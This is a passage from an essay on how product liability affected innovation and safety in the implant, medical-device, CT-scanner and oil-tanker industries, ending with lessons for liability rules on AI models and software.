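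Even a wealthy company can decide that the risk of liability is worth taking. DuPont's pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, conclude from internal documents disclosed in trials that polluting was a rational decision given the chance of detection, even if prevention cost less than the damage to people's health. This is a single case, and it came to light only because people sued. Still, DuPont's calculation resembles that of the taxi company that investigates late braking only if victims could prove enough of the harm.

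### Suppliers that stopped selling

DuPont also supplied the polymer for jaw implants made by a smaller company, Vitek. Each implant contained about five cents' worth. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m, about what it would have taken in by supplying polymer for 800 million implants.

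DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992. About 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the remaining suppliers required implant makers to promise to reimburse them and to prove they had enough insurance or other assets to do so.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Innovation by the companies that supplied materials for implants didn't decline, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

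No statute had changed in 1990, so the study measures the effect of a sudden rise in expected liability. Patients' loss of confidence in implants could also explain some of the decline, so Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign implant makers, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by the American companies fell significantly even relative to patenting by the foreign ones.

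In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. The exemption works much like channelling, and it leaves patients with the same problem if the implant maker goes bankrupt.

The 36% figure measures inventions and doesn't directly measure injuries. Some of the missing implants would have helped patients, and others might have harmed them. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1bn a year, but they don't subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

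They expect similar withdrawals in AI and robotics, where harm is hard to predict and many of the companies selling finished products are start-ups that could go bankrupt. Suppose a model developer earns £500 a month from a start-up whose app advises patients on their medicines, and one bad answer could lead to a £10m claim. The developer could forbid medical uses and lose little income. The ban would protect patients if the app was dangerous, but leave them worse off if the app was better than the advice they would otherwise get.

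If the original developer withdraws, a start-up can download an open-weight model, an option the implant makers lacked. Its medical app might then run on a model that no developer monitors.

### Safer scanners and delayed devices

In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The hospital had set up its CT scanner wrongly. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation. Liability rules stayed the same, but *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) shows that the industry's inventions changed.

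One study compared eight categories of radiation safety patents with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010, safety patenting was about 110% higher than the trend in the other categories would have predicted. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices.

Manufacturers responded to the publicity with simple changes at first, such as displaying the dose and warning the operator when it was too high. They also revived a method of building images that the industry had shelved in the 1970s because it took too long to compute. It could cut the dose by up to 90%, though the early images took longer to produce and looked artificially smooth. Doctors responded to the publicity by ordering about 20% fewer high-radiation procedures relative to low-radiation X-rays.

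Liability was at most part of the reason. Hospitals may have wanted safer scanners to avoid lawsuits, but patients were also frightened, and the regulator wrote to the manufacturers' association to suggest improvements. The regulator had found that the scanners complied with its rules and would not have caused overdoses if the hospitals had used them as instructed. If responsibility had strictly followed fault, the manufacturers would have had little to do, but they could still make the hospitals' mistake harder to repeat.

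Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass litigation over a type of device were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type while the litigation continued, which was about seven years on average. Their other products were unaffected, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

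The devices that companies did introduce during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because a product that attracts mass litigation usually has obvious problems. But the results are more encouraging than those of the implant study, where the lawsuits targeted a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product and could leave the market.

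Legal advice may partly explain the delay in introducing new devices. A claimant can use a redesign to argue that the original was defective, so lawyers recommend caution about changing a product during a case. Under EU rules, a better version doesn't in itself prove that the old one was defective, which should reduce this problem.

Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. For two decades the American regulator kept accident reports on about 100 types of device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were available significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. A liability rule may therefore have little effect on a developer that holds the only logs.

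### Tankers before the double hull

After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased shipowners' liability for spills and phased out most single-hulled tankers between 1995 and 2015. The gap between these dates makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of the two measures.

According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), tankers and barges caused 18 spills of more than a million gallons each in American waters between 1973 and 1990, and none between 1991 and 1995. The double-hull rule had barely started, so it couldn't explain the improvement. At the earlier rate of about one large spill a year, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1%. The decline was therefore probably real, even though one large spill would have changed the totals dramatically.

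The cause is much less certain, because the council had no comparison group. The higher liability came at the same time as compulsory spill planning and tougher port inspections. People in the industry told the council's committee that awareness of liability had improved the ships. The committee couldn't confirm this, partly because the Coast Guard's data for 1990 didn't include the total number of ships inspected.

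Oil companies that hired tankers also inspected them more systematically and began to share their reports. A tanker's operator had 14 days to comment on a report before other companies could read it. This is the closest that any of these industries comes to evidence about monitoring, but nobody measured how many spills the monitoring prevented. An AI developer's customers could share incident reports in a similar way, though few could inspect a model as thoroughly as an oil company can inspect a ship.

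In 1991, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that some shipowners were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, and that industry officials thought some of these methods could lead to more spills. Tanker owners had warned Congress that unlimited liability would shift oil transport from large, responsible firms to companies with one ship and few assets.

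The hull rule, by contrast, left little to the owners' judgement. The council calculated that double hulls on every vessel would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings. Where engineers already know what to build, requiring it may be more reliable than threatening damages.

### Applying the results to software

Aircraft makers had no practical way to redesign old planes, but a software company can update a product years after selling it. If legislators ended the company's liability for older cars, owners might take more care, but the company would also have less reason to send updates. The 11% fall in aircraft accidents therefore can't show whether ending liability would make cars safer or more dangerous overall.

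How much the user can do to prevent harm also matters. Pilots decide when to fly and whether to have the plane inspected, while a robotaxi passenger decides little beyond whether to ride. The retailer with the refund agent is more like a pilot, since it controls the payment system and can install the card rule. If the agent's developer had to cover every misdirected refund, the retailer might well become less careful.

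Remote updates should also make redesign faster than in these industries. The Coast Guard concluded that owners couldn't feasibly rebuild existing single-hulled tankers, so those ships kept their single hulls until they were retired. A software company could add the equivalent of a dose alert to every car within days. It could spread a mistake just as quickly, so a liability rule that encourages fast corrections also needs to encourage testing them.

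The average device litigation lasted seven years, and a developer could replace its AI model several times in that period. The verdict might then concern a model that nobody uses anymore, and it would improve safety only if engineers had expected it and acted earlier. Researchers would also have trouble separating the effect of a new liability rule from the effect of the next model.

Software faults also repeat across a fleet. Twenty thousand small planes have different pilots and maintenance histories, so their accidents are largely independent evidence. If 20,000 taxis receive the same faulty update, their crashes are closer to a single event. Researchers would have to compare companies or software versions, and there may be only a handful of either. Losses could follow the pattern of tanker spills, with several quiet years and then one enormous loss.
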